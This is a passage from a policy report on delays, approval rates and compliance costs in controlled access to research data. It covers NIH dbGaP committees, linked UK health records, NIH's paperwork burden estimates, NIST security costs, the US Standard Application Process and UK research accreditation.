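Once a request reaches the committee, a small omission can delay it for longer than the review itself takes. Cathy Laurie, a University of Washington researcher with long experience of dbGaP, told NIH in 2017 that committees generally worked quickly, but that anything missing from the complicated application could cause a long delay. Harvard reported that some decisions took a couple of months or more. In the worst cases, the committee then rejected the request over something like a missing ethics letter, which the university could have supplied at the start.

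Both suggested that software check applications for completeness before a committee sees them. This would catch clerical mistakes on the day the applicant makes them, though it would not make reviews faster. DPUK similarly checks proposals for detail, usually as soon as they arrive. Of its first 160 proposals, 40 failed this check and never reached a committee.

Applicants can also take longer to revise an application than reviewers took to respond to it. *From concept to approval* describes a Belgian pilot study that aimed to link genomic and health survey data with other records. The researchers applied to an ethics committee in March 2023 and received feedback in April. They reconsidered the study's scope, partly because they were still finding out which other records they could link, and resubmitted in December. The ethics committee approved the new version in March 2024, and Belgium's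 Information Security Committee, which also had to approve it, did so in May.

The whole process took about 14 months, including roughly eight between the first feedback and the resubmission. The ethics committee cannot fairly be blamed for all of that time, but the researchers did not control all of it either, because they had to go back and forth with several data providers and an overworked data protection officer.

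### After approval

How soon researchers get data after approval depends on where the data are stored. At DPUK, they usually get access within 24 hours of returning a signed agreement if the platform already holds the data. If the original study has to upload the data for each project, the upload typically takes about two weeks, according to Bauermeister and colleagues. BioData Catalyst already hosts its data, but a new dbGaP approval can take a week or longer to appear there.

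An investigator with an approved project can add a member of her own laboratory as a "downloader", and BioData Catalyst says the change takes about 24 hours to appear. A postdoc added this way can get the data in about a day, while getting the same data through a new project would take months. Most of the wait therefore comes from opening a project. For the added person, the main safeguard is the supervisor's judgement.

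Large files also take time to download. In 2017 Harvard told NIH that downloading The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of tumour data, could take several weeks. After identifying a dataset, the Santa Cruz group needs five to six months on average to have it ready for research. A straightforward approval takes two to three of those months, so finding out what the files contain and checking their quality must take up much of the rest.

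Applicants sometimes gain access to the wrong dataset. Learned and colleagues wanted measurements of gene activity and asked a paper's author which dataset held them. They applied, waited a few months for permission, and found that the dataset contained whole genomes. The gene activity data were in another, mislabeled dataset, so they had to apply again. The European archive that held both datasets gave little information about their contents before approval, whereas dbGaP lists many technical details in advance.

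In another case, the group asked for tumour data from a 2017 paper but could not apply until the data were posted that November. The data holder refused in January 2018 because it planned to release everything through a cloud platform. The platform opened in April 2018, but the data were still not on it in March 2019.

### Differences between NIH committees

Applicants have described very different waits at NIH's committees. Manish Gala, of Massachusetts General Hospital, told NIH in 2017 that several committees decided within one to three business days. The charter of a National Cancer Institute committee promised a review within 21 business days, but he said investigators had recently been waiting two months, even for renewals. Booz Allen Hamilton put the usual review at one to two months. The Sleep Research Society said experienced applicants got a quick answer.

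Several commenters complained about inconsistency as well as slowness. Li-San Wang, who coordinated data for a project at the University of Pennsylvania, said that committees had no consistent turnaround time and that a rejected applicant could not appeal to another committee. Joel Hirschhorn, a geneticist at the Broad Institute, said that almost every time he renewed or amended a project that used nearly 100 datasets, at least one committee asked for changes, sometimes contradicting another committee's request. He compared the combined effect to "death by a thousand cuts", though he found most of the individual requests reasonable.

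Daniel MacArthur, also at the Broad Institute, had applied for more than 30 datasets. He said one committee had suddenly refused several requests it had previously approved, because its membership had changed. He, Laurie and the British company Genomics plc all said they were also delayed because, when they added a dataset to an existing project, the system sent their already approved requests back for review too.

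Nobody can tell how typical these accounts are without measured times for each committee. In its current instructions to applicants, NIH explains what each status label means, such as "DAC review" for a request that is with the committee, but not how long a request usually keeps that label. In its comments on NIH's latest policy proposal, the medical informatics association AMIA asked the agency to assess approval timelines.

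### Three datasets under three committees

An analysis that needs several datasets cannot start until the slowest committee has approved its request. Suppose a researcher needs to combine three datasets. She takes 14 days to prepare the requests and her university takes 28 days to sign them, so all three committees receive them on day 42. Committee A is as fast as the quickest committees Gala described, B takes the DPUK median, and C takes two months. Each dataset arrives a week after approval.

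| Committee | Review time | Approval | Data arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 days | Day 45 | Day 52 |
| B | 28 days | Day 70 | Day 77 |
| C | 60 days | Day 102 | Day 109 |

The average review takes about 30 days, which would suggest a start on day 79. She actually starts on day 109, because the review part of her wait is the longest of the three times:

T = P + S + max(R₁, R₂, R₃) + D

Making A or B faster would not help her. If C decided within 21 business days (about 29 calendar days), she could start a month earlier, on day 78.

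A revision delays the date she has all the data only if that committee then finishes last. If A returns her request and she takes 14 days to correct it, A's data arrive on day 69, still long before C's. If B returns it instead, B's data arrive last, on day 119.

The staggered approvals also shorten the time she can use all three datasets together. Each approval lasts a year, so A's runs out on day 410, which gives her 301 days with the full set before she must renew. Learned and colleagues describe having to track several such deadlines at once. BioData Catalyst warns that users may lose access while a renewal is pending, so a slow committee can interrupt a project as well as delay its start.

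Real review times vary, which makes the problem worse. DPUK's median of 28 days and mean of 40 fit a model in which a pending request has the same chance of a decision every day. Under that model, if the committees decide independently, a project that needs three decisions has a one-in-eight chance of getting them all within 28 days. The median wait for the last decision is 63 days with three committees and 108 days with ten. The model probably underestimates the longest waits. It implies that fewer than 1% of requests would go 200 days without a decision, but DPUK closed 21% for lack of a response, although in some of those cases it was the applicant who hadn't responded.

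DPUK lets researchers send one application to several committees, which saves time on preparation. Many projects need this, as the first 120 to reach committees produced 396 separate requests. But each study's committee still decides separately, so researchers have to wait for the slowest decision before they have full approval. Hirschhorn's 2017 proposal went further and would have given each project a single committee to decide on it. In comments on NIH's new policy, FASEB (2026), a federation of biological research societies, noted that the agency's controlled repositories are still spread across many institutes and use several access systems. It suggested that NIH consider merging some of them.

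### Linked health records in the UK

The longest recent waits come from studies that combine records from several public bodies. In *The Road to Hell Winds On*, Taylor, Pagel and colleagues (2026) describe two studies of congenital heart disease they ran at University College London. The first, LAUNCHES, linked five national datasets. Preparation took two months, and each regulator then took four to nine months to approve the study. The final dataset arrived two and a half years after the study began.

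The second study, CHAMPION, reused the LAUNCHES data and added more, so the team expected an easier process, but it had to start again. Individual approvals took between 1 and 22 months, and the wait again depended on the slowest one, so the team needed 22 months to get permission to reuse data that the university already held. The additional datasets took another 18 months, bringing the total to three years and four months.

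The pandemic explains part of this, because regulators gave priority to COVID-19 research. Other delays had nothing to do with review. Three of the nine data extracts arrived with missing fields or detail, and the corrected versions took 4, 5 and 17 months. Two of the organisations responsible for the data were replaced while the team was asking to amend the study, and the new ones had no process for handling the request. The team waited six months for one approval and a year for the other.

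Delays also led to more applications, because studies often needed an extension when data arrived late. A minor change, such as extending the end date or adding a researcher, took one to four months for each approval it needed. One larger amendment took ten months for approvals and another seven months for updated audit and mortality data. Another dataset requested in that amendment arrived two years late, when the study had one month of funding left.

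A third study, begun in 2023, gives a more recent measurement. Its team later applied to NHS England, which runs the health service, for hospital records. The team waited six months for a case officer, partly because of staff shortages and partly because the study was too complex for a new automated process. Working through the application took another five months. The records arrived just under a year after submission, though the files needed to link them had not yet come. A long wait is poor evidence of careful review, since more than half of this one passed before anyone started on the application.

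HDR UK's *The legal framework governing access to health data for research* explains that a study using records from more than one UK nation may need parallel approvals, because equivalent records from England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland can fall under different legal routes.

The government plans to simplify access through a new Health Data Research Service, with a single entry point and standard agreements. The House of Lords Library (2026) reported that the first parts should launch by the end of 2026. A single entry point could reduce repeated applications and the number of committees each project waits for. It would not by itself shorten the six-month wait for a case officer, which was partly due to a lack of staff.

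## What the paperwork costs researchers and institutions

NIH estimates that the forms for one dbGaP request take less than two hours of staff time, and that all applicants together spend about 8,085 hours a year on them. This estimate leaves out the largest cost, which is computer systems that meet a federal security standard. Since January 2025, a university has needed such systems before it can truthfully sign the forms, and some universities estimate that one costs about $100,000 in the first year.

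### NIH's estimate

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, US agencies must estimate how much time their forms take and submit the forms to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for approval. In its February 2026 submission, NIH estimated that a first request takes an investigator 45 minutes and that the signing official needs 30 minutes to review and certify it. A renewal or close-out at the end of the year adds an estimated 15 minutes for the investigator and 18 for the official, bringing the total to 108 minutes, or 1.8 hours, per request.

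NIH multiplied these times by 4,492 requests, four from each of 1,123 investigators. It then added the time other researchers and their officials spend registering studies and submitting data.

| Form | Investigator | Signing official | Number a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 4,492 | 5,615 |
| Renewal or close-out | 15 minutes | 18 minutes | 4,492 | 2,470 |
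| *All access forms* | | | | *8,085* |
| Study registration and data submission | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 1,132 | 1,699 |
| *Total* | | | | *9,784* |

NIH valued this time at average hourly wages of $49.01 for investigators and $59.83 for officials. At those rates, the access forms cost applicants $435,122 a year, or about $97 per request. Including data submission, the total is $524,465 a year.

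The calculation includes only one renewal or close-out per request, but a three-year project needs two renewals and a close-out. If projects typically lasted three years and all 4,492 requests were first requests, renewals and close-outs would take about 7,400 hours a year instead of 2,470, bringing the total for access to about 13,000 hours.

NIH puts its own cost at $7.5 million a year, 14 times the estimated combined cost to everyone who fills in the forms. The money pays for the staff, hardware and software that run dbGaP's registration, submission and access systems. Most of the staff listed are software developers, content specialists and managers, and there is no line for the time data access committee members spend on reviews. The figure may be out of date. It matches the 2022 total to the dollar, although NIH now lists fewer staff and the items on the current list add up to about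 $5.9 million.

### Why the total fell from 158,776 hours

The previous approved estimate, from NIH (2022), was 158,776 hours. NIH says the estimate fell because fewer people apply and each files four requests a year instead of ten. Judging by its earlier estimates, a large fall in use seems unlikely.

| Estimate | Investigators | Requests each | Hours per request, with renewal | Requests NIH counted per year | Total hours |
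|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 633 | 2 | 1.8 | 933 | 2,505 |
| 2019 | 1,500 | 2 | 1.8 | 2,300 | 5,850 |
| November 2022 | 3,900 | 10 | 4 | Not given | 158,776 |
| July 2025 (draft) | 4,000 | 6 | 1 (no renewal) | Not given | 25,950 |
| February 2026 | 1,123 | 4 | 1.8 | 4,430 | 9,784 |

NIH's figure for access alone fell from 156,000 hours in 2022 to 8,085 in 2026, a factor of about 19. The number of investigators fell by a factor of 3.5, the requests per investigator by 2.5, and the time per request by 2.2. NIH's explanation does not mention the drop in time per request. In 2022 NIH allowed a full hour for each person on each form, though it also wrote that it did not expect any changes to the forms to affect the burden. With the usual times, the 2022 figure would have been about 70,000 hours.

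NIH's figures for the number of requests probably changed mostly because it counted them differently. In 2016, NIH averaged two years of actual requests, and it used the same method in NIH (2019) and the 2026 estimate. By that measure, requests have grown from 933 to 2,300 to 4,430 a year. The 2022 estimate implies 39,000 a year, with no count to support it. That figure is close to GAO's total of 47,200 for fiscal year 2023, so NIH may have counted every consent group separately in 2022.

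NIH's July 2025 draft (NIH, 2025) supports this reading. In it, NIH assumed 4,000 investigators, but seven months later it counted 1,123. A two-year average could hardly fall that far in seven months. The draft's figures were also inconsistent, with investigators filing 24,000 requests a year and officials certifying only 9,000, although every request needs an official's signature.

Some of the decline may still be real. NIH counted a quarter fewer investigators in 2026 than in 2019, though they filed more requests. The latest average covers two years, probably including 2025, when NIH introduced the security standard and barred institutions in countries of concern.

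### What the minutes leave out

NIH bases its time estimates on simulations of the forms, and the 2026 estimates are the same as those from 2016. In 2019 it said that the 45 minutes for a first request include finding suitable datasets, preparing the research use statement and completing the form. That might be realistic for someone who already knows which dataset they want, but it is much too short for a search like the Santa Cruz group's, which first led to the wrong dataset.

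The estimate leaves out ethics review, which more than half of the dbGaP users in the 2010 survey had gone through. NIH has not published a measured figure for the time this takes. As an illustration, if half of NIH's 1,123 investigators spent five hours a year on an ethics application, that would add about 2,800 hours, a third of the current total for access.

Revisions would add less time, about 1,600 hours at about 1.3 rounds per request, even if every revision took as long as the original.

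NIH counts the time of investigators and signing officials, but not the time of the lawyers who review the terms or the IT director named on the form. The 30 minutes it counts for the signing official makes sense only if other people have already done most of the checking, since few officials could investigate everything they vouch for in half an hour.

For *Investigating the Roles and Responsibilities of Institutional Signing Officials*, Baek and Lawson surveyed 56 signing officials at US research institutions in early 2023. The results show how much officials do besides handling access requests, though Baek and Lawson did not ask how long a request takes. Just over half of the officials expected more than 250 of their institution's NIH grant applications that year to fall under a new data-sharing policy, and a third thought signing officials should be mainly responsible for compliance with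 it. Only 12 of the 52 who answered said their institution tracked where its researchers deposited data. Just 19% of the officials contacted took part, so the results may not be typical.

The survey also found that when a consent form does not make clear whether data can be open, 27% of responding officials always put the data under controlled access and 52% sometimes do. This protects participants whose wishes are unclear, but it adds to other officials' work, because every later user must file a request and have an official at their own institution sign it.

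### A box to tick and a system to build

NIH added the security standard to the application as a few checkboxes. Currie (2025), in *Modification of Original dbGaP Authorized Access Forms*, asked OMB on NIH's behalf to approve the new wording, which NIH treated as a nonsubstantive change to the form. Signing officials used to certify that their institution's own security policies were sufficient. They now attest that every system used to store or analyse the data meets NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent international standard, and the investigator ticks a similar box.

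Ticking a box takes seconds, which may be why NIH's time estimates did not change, but complying with the security standard can take much longer. The standard covers who can log in, how the institution encrypts data and how it responds to a breach, among other things. According to CASC's *NIST SP 800-171* (2025), a guide from an association of academic computing centres, an institution must document how it meets each of at least 320 detailed objectives, or when it will. Building a compliant system on site takes at least a year. At Wake Forest CTSI, the work involved more than 25 internal teams as well as outside contractors.

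CASC collected two sets of cost estimates, one from COGR's survey of its members and one from a federal programme that certifies defence contractors.

| Cost | Smaller institution | Larger institution |
|---|---|---|
| IT (COGR survey) | $12,500 | About $147,000 |
| Preparation and training (COGR survey) | $7,400 | $65,555 |
| Self-assessment covering three years (federal estimate) | $37,196 | $48,827 |
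| Outside assessment (federal estimate) | $104,670 | $117,768 |

In the survey, smaller institutions are those that spend under $100 million a year on research. The figures exclude new high-performance computing equipment. NIH does not expect an outside assessment, so most applicants can avoid that cost.

Individual universities report higher costs. Susan Tapert, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, San Diego, told NIH that her university had received a quote of about $100,000 up front and $80,000 a year for a system that meets the standard. The University of Miami's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework* lists $100,000 for the first year and $50,000 for each later year, plus $700 to $5,300 a year for computing. The university tells researchers to budget for the secure system in each project that needs one.

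How much of this a researcher pays depends on her university. At the University of California, Riverside, the university's computing service covers the secure infrastructure and the labour to run it, while projects pay for computing, storage and administrative fees, including $135 for setup. Washington University in St. Louis's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* requires the centre or department that runs a computing facility to pay for the facility's compliance. The facility also needs an internal review every year and an external one every three years, which is more than NIH requires.

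NIH's estimate includes none of this spending. NIH wrote in its March 2026 notice that there are "no costs to respondents other than their time" (NIH, 2026). Six universities paying the running costs that Tapert described would together spend $480,000 a year, more than NIH's estimate for all access requests.

However, dbGaP does not account for the full cost of every secure system. Universities with Defense Department contracts have had to meet the standard since 2018, and they can use the same systems for other sensitive data. More than half of CASC's members chose to upgrade an existing system for health records, which takes less time than building a new one. If a university already has a suitable system with spare capacity, adding a dbGaP project may cost very little.

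### Costs per request, per institution and per year

Suppose the geneticist from the earlier example needs data from two consent groups for three years. She files two requests, renews each twice and closes them out. By NIH's figures, she and her signing official spend 5.8 hours on the forms, and that time is worth about $315. If she worked at Miami and her project had to pay the listed prices, security would cost $200,000 over the three years, not including computing.

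These costs grow in different ways, so they discourage different applicants.

| Cost | Examples | What increases it | Whom it is most likely to discourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per request | 1.25 hours for the first form, plus any ethics or legal review | More datasets | Projects that combine many small datasets, and researchers who only want to test an idea |
| Per institution | About $100,000 to set up a secure system | Having no suitable system already | Colleges and small companies with few users of the data |
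| Per year | $50,000 to $80,000 to run the system, plus renewals | A longer project | Researchers between grants, and long studies without steady funding |

An institution's cost per project depends most on how many projects share the expense. At the prices Tapert gave, a secure system costs $340,000 over its first three years. That is $3,400 per project for a university with 100 projects and $170,000 per project for a college with two. A large university would probably need a bigger system, but its cost per project would still be much lower. Self-assessment also costs small institutions more per project, because they pay about three-quarters as much as larger ones and have fewer projects to share the cost.

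In its *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy*, COGR likewise expects the costs to be heaviest for institutions that have neither their own compliant system nor an outside provider. It advises investigators to include security in their grant budgets. That helps those who are about to apply for a grant, but not those who have no grant or whose budget is already fixed. Tapert expected the 8-to-12-month wait for a secure system to discourage junior investigators in particular.

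None of these burdens depends on whether the applicant intends to misuse the data. The security standard may reduce accidental leaks, but a dishonest researcher at a rich university can use the secure system the university has already paid for.

### The 2026 comments and NIH's case

Nobody commented on the July 2025 draft of NIH's burden estimate, but the controlled-access policy NIH proposed that December drew 142 comments. Many came from universities and their associations, which would have to pay for compliance and so have a reason to stress the cost.

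Several groups objected that the policy would apply one standard to data with very different risks. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, called the standard appropriate for highly sensitive data that could affect national security, but argued that few NIH-funded datasets are that risky. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) also wanted a risk-based approach and warned of "a tremendous burden on academic institutions and researchers". AMIA (2026) asked NIH to avoid prescriptive security rules that burden institutions with few resources.

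Others feared that the standard would apply to many more computers. CASC, in its comment on NIH's draft, concluded that it would cover the listed types of human data from the moment researchers produce them, not just copies from a repository. The Association of American Universities (AAU) quoted the University of Pittsburgh's warning that electronic health record systems were not designed to meet the standard and that their vendors have no obligation or commercial reason to change them. If NIH reads the policy as CASC does, the cost would also fall on hospitals and clinics that collect data for research, even if they never request data from a repository.

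NIH acknowledged in its 2014 policy that sharing data costs money, calling the necessary resources "not trivial". It also points out that approved users get free access to data that cost millions of dollars to produce. For a large project, even $100,000 may be far less than the cost of recruiting and sequencing a new group of participants. This argument is weaker for a small project that needs the data for a few months.

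NIH gives separate reasons for the forms and for the security standard. It argues that without annual reports it would know less about how people use the data and have less oversight, and that breaches could become more common. It has not estimated how many breaches the reports prevent. Currie said the new checkboxes were meant to ensure that security is up to date and matches the sensitivity of the data. NIH (2026) cites the protection of participants and recent national security directives as reasons for the proposed policy.

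NIH has also made the standard easier to meet than its wording suggests. Users with existing agreements did not have to comply until renewal, and CASC reports that NIH accepts a dated plan for any controls an institution has not yet implemented. NIH refused to postpone the January 2025 deadline, but COGR's *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) notes that NIH will let institutions deviate from some controls under certain conditions. Some universities may be stricter than NIH requires, perhaps because a false attestation would be made in the university's name. UCSD, for example, refuses to sign until systems comply.

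NIH's new application system should save some time on forms, for instance by simplifying renewal for projects that have not changed, but it does not reduce the much larger cost of security. Tapert proposed that NIH match security requirements to the sensitivity of the data and host a shared secure system so that each campus would not have to build its own. Small institutions would gain the most from a shared system because they have the fewest projects to spread the cost over.

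## Approval and waiting at national statistical agencies

National statistical agencies check the researcher as well as the project, but US agencies still approved 80% of the applications they decided in the first year of a shared application system, close to the NIH rate of about 78% in 2023. The strictest US check, a background investigation, starts only after an agency has approved the project. The 80% therefore doesn't account for researchers who fail that check, so the similar rates don't show that personal checks are useless. The UK statistics authority reports how many researchers and projects it has accredited, but an approval rate can't be calculated from those totals.

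### Getting a project approved in the US

The US Census Bureau and partner agencies let outside researchers analyse confidential records at Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), secure facilities where researchers use the data without taking a copy away. The records describe individual people, households and companies, so a leak could expose a person's income or a firm's sales.

Researchers used to apply to each statistical agency separately. The Evidence Act of 2018 required a common procedure, and in December 2022 the government opened the Standard Application Process, a single online portal for 16 agencies. The U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) direct applicants there. Garnier's *One Front Door, Years in the Making* (2026) reports that the portal moved to a government web address in June 2026.

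On the form, applicants describe the project's methods, planned outputs and timeline, list the variables they need, and explain why public data would not be enough. According to Madray's *The Standard Application Process*, they also describe the benefits to the agency and, for some agencies, give their citizenship. All the agencies use the same review criteria. Under SAP Portal's *Criteria for the Review and Disposition of Applications*, a project must have a statistical purpose and must fit the privacy notices or consent statements that the agency used when it collected the data. The second requirement serves the same purpose as NIH's data use limitations.

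The Census Bureau has long wanted the research it allows to benefit its own programmes. U.S. Census Bureau (2010) told researchers to discuss a preliminary proposal with the administrator of their local centre, who would consider whether the project was feasible, fitted the Bureau's mission and was likely to benefit its programmes. A harmless project could be rejected because the Bureau had no use for the results. Administrators still help applicants draft proposals, partly to "improve the likelihood of approval", according to U.S. Census Bureau's *About the Agency*. They can also dissuade researchers from submitting proposals that have no chance of approval, which are then never recorded as refusals.

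Reviewers can approve an application, refuse it or ask for changes. Government policy gives an agency 84 days to review a request for its own data, or 168 days if several agencies must agree. There is no deadline if the project needs approval from someone outside the system, such as a state government. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages the portal, tells reviewers that the time an applicant spends making changes doesn't count toward the deadline.

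An applicant can appeal a refusal and should get an answer within eight weeks. According to NCSES, she may supply new information but may not revise the application. She can't appeal if the refusal is based on a legal requirement, such as citizenship.

### The background check

Researchers with an approved Census project can't use the data until they have Special Sworn Status. To get it, they must give fingerprints, pass a background investigation and swear an oath to protect the data for life, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*. Wrongful disclosure is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. By contrast, a dbGaP user who breaks the terms mainly risks losing access to NIH's data.

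A researcher can submit the paperwork for her investigation only after the Bureau has approved her project, and the Bureau tells researchers to allow at least three to four months for this step. In the portal's first year, project approval took about 115 days on average. Together the two steps would take about seven to eight months, not including the time spent writing and revising the proposal. Running them at the same time could nearly halve the wait, but at the first-year refusal rate, about a quarter of the investigations would be wasted on people whose projects the Bureau later refused.

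NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2023* (2024) explains that some agencies require only a licensing agreement, while others require a more extensive background check. Agencies don't accept each other's checks or security training, so a researcher who uses data from two agencies may have to do very similar training twice. NCSES recommended exploring a "researcher passport" that every agency would recognise. Its *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) still listed simpler credentialing as a goal.

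NCSES does not report how many approved applicants fail these checks or give up while waiting. If 5% of researchers with approved Census projects failed the background investigation, the share of decided applications that led to access would fall from 74% to 70%, but the published approval rate would stay the same. Some people with a criminal record may also never apply because they expect to fail. The check can confirm an identity and reveal past offences but is less likely to catch someone with a clean record who plans to misuse the data.

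### Decisions in the portal's first year

Agencies received 529 applications between 8 December 2022 and 8 December 2023. They approved 205, refused 52 and had yet to decide 272, including some that applicants were revising. These figures varied widely between agencies.

| Agency | Received | Approved | Refused | Approval rate, decided applications | Average days to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
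| Statistics of Income (tax data) | 114 | 23 | 21 | 52% | 142 |
| National Center for Education Statistics | 106 | 41 | 14 | 75% | 53 |
| Census Bureau | 78 | 20 | 7 | 74% | 115 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 74 | 55 | 7 | 89% | 9 |
| National Center for Health Statistics | 73 | 33 | 1 | 97% | 47 |
| Seven others | 84 | 33 | 2 | 94% | 11 to 76 |

Statistics of Income, a division of the Internal Revenue Service, made 21 of the 52 refusals. Without it, the overall approval rate would have been 85%. The division takes applications once a year and brings researchers in through temporary personnel agreements, so it may have had more good applicants than places.

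The Census Bureau's approval rate is uncertain because it is based on only 27 decisions. If we treat those decisions as a random sample, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 87%. That range includes NIH's 78%, so the Bureau could be somewhat stricter than NIH or more lenient.

The two slowest agencies in the table also approved the smallest shares of applications. This is weak evidence that longer review catches more bad ones, because both agencies had other reasons to be slow. Many of the Census Bureau's datasets need approval from agencies outside the system, and Statistics of Income had trouble moving to the new portal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics approved applications in nine days on average and still refused 7 of the 62 it decided.

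The overall approval rate has varied since the launch. Madray reports 89% in July 2023, 80% in December 2023, 69% in April 2024 and 76% in September 2024. These are probably running totals, since the December figure matches the total for the first year. Timing may explain part of the early decline. Agencies took an average of 55 days to approve an application and 111 to refuse one, so approvals were overrepresented among the first decisions.

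Timing does not seem to explain the whole drop. Statistics of Income still had 70 applications to decide in December 2023. If it had approved those at the same 52% rate, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 74%. Either that division became stricter or other agencies were also refusing more.

Many applications are also missing from later counts. NCSES had counted 529 applications in the first year, but as of September 2024, Madray counted only 451 submitted in 2022 and 2023 combined. NCSES now excludes applications that researchers withdraw, and the portal automatically withdraws any that are inactive for six months. If withdrawals explain the gap, at least 78 of the first-year applications, or 15%, were withdrawn.

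### When agencies stop taking applications

In 2025 the agencies received 317 applications. NCSES reports an average review time of 53 days when one agency decided and 129 days when several did, both within the limits. But four agencies stopped reviewing applications, postponed their application window or withdrew datasets that year, which pushed some reviews past the limits. Applications stuck at a paused agency may not be in the averages.

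The education statistics agency paused in March and Statistics of Income in May. The agency that runs the national drug-use survey paused in June and planned to resume in January 2026. In July the Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to all but six datasets, although those six account for about 80% of its applications. The agencies cited staff and resource shortages, and Statistics of Income was also under a freeze on personnel work.

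These closures also affected approved projects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cancelled ongoing projects that used suspended data, except for some on fatal workplace injuries, which could continue until June 2026. Statistics of Income put on hold the projects it had approved in 2024 because it could not bring the researchers in.

The education agency and Statistics of Income were still closed to new applications in June 2026, according to the *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (SAP Portal, 2026). Together they had received 42% of all applications in the portal's first year. The approval rate doesn't count closures like these as refusals.

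### Accreditation in the UK

The Digital Economy Act 2017 allows UK public bodies to share de-identified data for research that serves the public good. The UK Statistics Authority must accredit the researcher, the project and the secure computing environment that holds the data, such as the Secure Research Service at the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The Authority drafted the accreditation criteria as part of a code of practice (UK Statistics Authority, 2018), which Parliament approved in July 2018. Since September 2021, the Authority has used the same framework for projects that request its own data under an older law.

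ADR UK's *Accredited researcher with an approved project* (2024) defines an accredited researcher as someone who has completed Safe Researcher Training and successfully applied to use data for a project. The definition includes no background investigation. The training should help prevent careless mistakes, but a dishonest person can pass it as easily as an honest one. The UK Statistics Authority also names accredited researchers and projects in its *Public Registers*, and it can withdraw accreditation from either.

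The Research Accreditation Panel, whose members include government officials and independent researchers, oversees the system. Its terms of reference, in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026), set five tests for a project, none of which concerns the applicant's character. The project must have public benefit and analytical merit, be feasible, deal adequately with privacy risks and have passed an ethical review.

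Before an application reaches the panel, the data's owner should normally have agreed to the project, and staff at the secure environment check the application against a standard tool. The Authority's staff can then accredit a simple, low-risk project. A more complex one goes to several panel members, who have five working days to respond and must all approve it. A researcher can appeal only on the grounds that the panel broke its procedures or committed some other material irregularity.

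The panel accredited more than 6,200 researchers and 1,300 projects in its first five years, according to *Research Accreditation Panel*, an anniversary article for the UK Statistics Authority by the panel's chair, Paul Boyle. Boyle does not say how many applications the panel received or refused.

Boyle reports that the average review time fell from 19 working days in 2021 to 1.75 in 2025. Staff approved 55% of the 2025 projects in an average of 0.63 days, while panel members took an average of 3.1 days on the rest. The panel used to wait for monthly meetings, but it now assesses applications online as they arrive. An application that came in at a random time would have waited about ten working days for the next monthly meeting, so around half of the old review time was probably spent waiting for a meeting.

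Letting staff approve simple projects accounts for much less of the improvement. If every project had taken the 3.1 days that complex ones took, the average would still have fallen by 84%. Staff approval may also have helped indirectly by giving panel members fewer applications to read.

### The rest of the wait

The UK panel's 1.75 days cover only the last check, and Boyle acknowledges that these reviews are one part of a longer process. The panel is working with the secure environments to find out how long the whole process takes, and plans to make them report their turnaround times regularly.

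Boyle also cites official criticism of access to UK data. The Office for Statistics Regulation says public data remain underused, and Cathie Sudlow's review describes barriers that delay the sharing of health data and its use in research. Some health data linkage falls outside the Digital Economy Act, so faster panel reviews may do little for projects like the heart-disease studies at University College London that waited years for linked records.

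The panel has discussed the problem several times. In June 2024 it considered whether secure environments had enough incentive to improve (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel minutes, 28 June 2024*, 2024). In December 2025 Boyle referred to a research council report on researchers' concerns about how data reach them, and noted that nobody regularly collects feedback on their experience (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel minutes, 8 December 2025*, 2025). The panel asked for a proposal to include such feedback when it accredits secure environments.

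At the same meeting, the ONS proposed ending exploratory projects, which let researchers try out data but not publish results. Demand was low, and the panel agreed that the arrangement was inefficient. The panel suggested that staff could instead give researchers quick tables of counts so they could check whether a sample was large enough. Such tables might have prevented some of the refusals and wasted applications at other data holders.

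The ONS's Integrated Data Service will no longer accept unsolicited external applications for new projects, although existing projects can continue, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes, 22 September 2025* (2025). The service is redirecting its resources to the ONS's own statistics.

The figures for the two countries start and stop at different points, so they can't be compared directly.

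| System and period | Applications and approvals | Average time | Checks on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US agencies, December 2022 to December 2023 | 205 of 257 decided applications approved (80%) | 55 calendar days to approve, 111 to refuse | Vary by agency, after approval |
| US Census Bureau, same period | 20 of 27 decided applications approved (74%) | About 115 calendar days to approve, then at least 3 to 4 months for sworn status | Fingerprints, background investigation, lifelong oath |
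| All US agencies, to September 2024 | 76% of decided applications approved | Not given for this period | Vary by agency, after approval |
| All US agencies, 2025 | 317 applications received | 53 calendar days for one agency, 129 for several | Vary by agency, after approval |
| UK panel, 2021 | Not given for this year | 19 working days for panel review | Safe Researcher Training |
| UK panel, 2025 | More than 240 projects accredited in the year to date | 1.75 working days for final review | Safe Researcher Training |

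### Reasons for refusal

NCSES does not break down the 52 first-year refusals by reason, but it does say that agencies cannot approve projects that would link datasets from two agencies with no agreement to share them or nowhere to combine them. Such a refusal has nothing to do with the applicant. NCSES hoped to use one or two of these projects to test a new data-linking service.

Citizenship rules are about the applicant, but like NIH's ban on countries of concern, they exclude a whole group without any assessment of the individual.

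The Census Bureau's page on the portal lists applications by title and requested data but doesn't give reasons for the decisions. The UK panel has committed to publishing summary information on rejections and the reasons for them, which could show whether it ever rejects anyone over their conduct or honesty. Neither NCSES's annual reports nor Boyle's article attributes a refusal to doubts about an individual applicant.

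## Researchers who do not apply and research that is not done

Approval rates cover only the people who apply, and small obstacles can stop many others from applying. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) found that after a Census data centre opened at a university, economists there published more than twice as many papers using confidential Census data, even though the Census Bureau still reviewed projects and vetted researchers. There is much less evidence on who avoids requesting genomic data.

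### Geneticists who avoided the sharing policy

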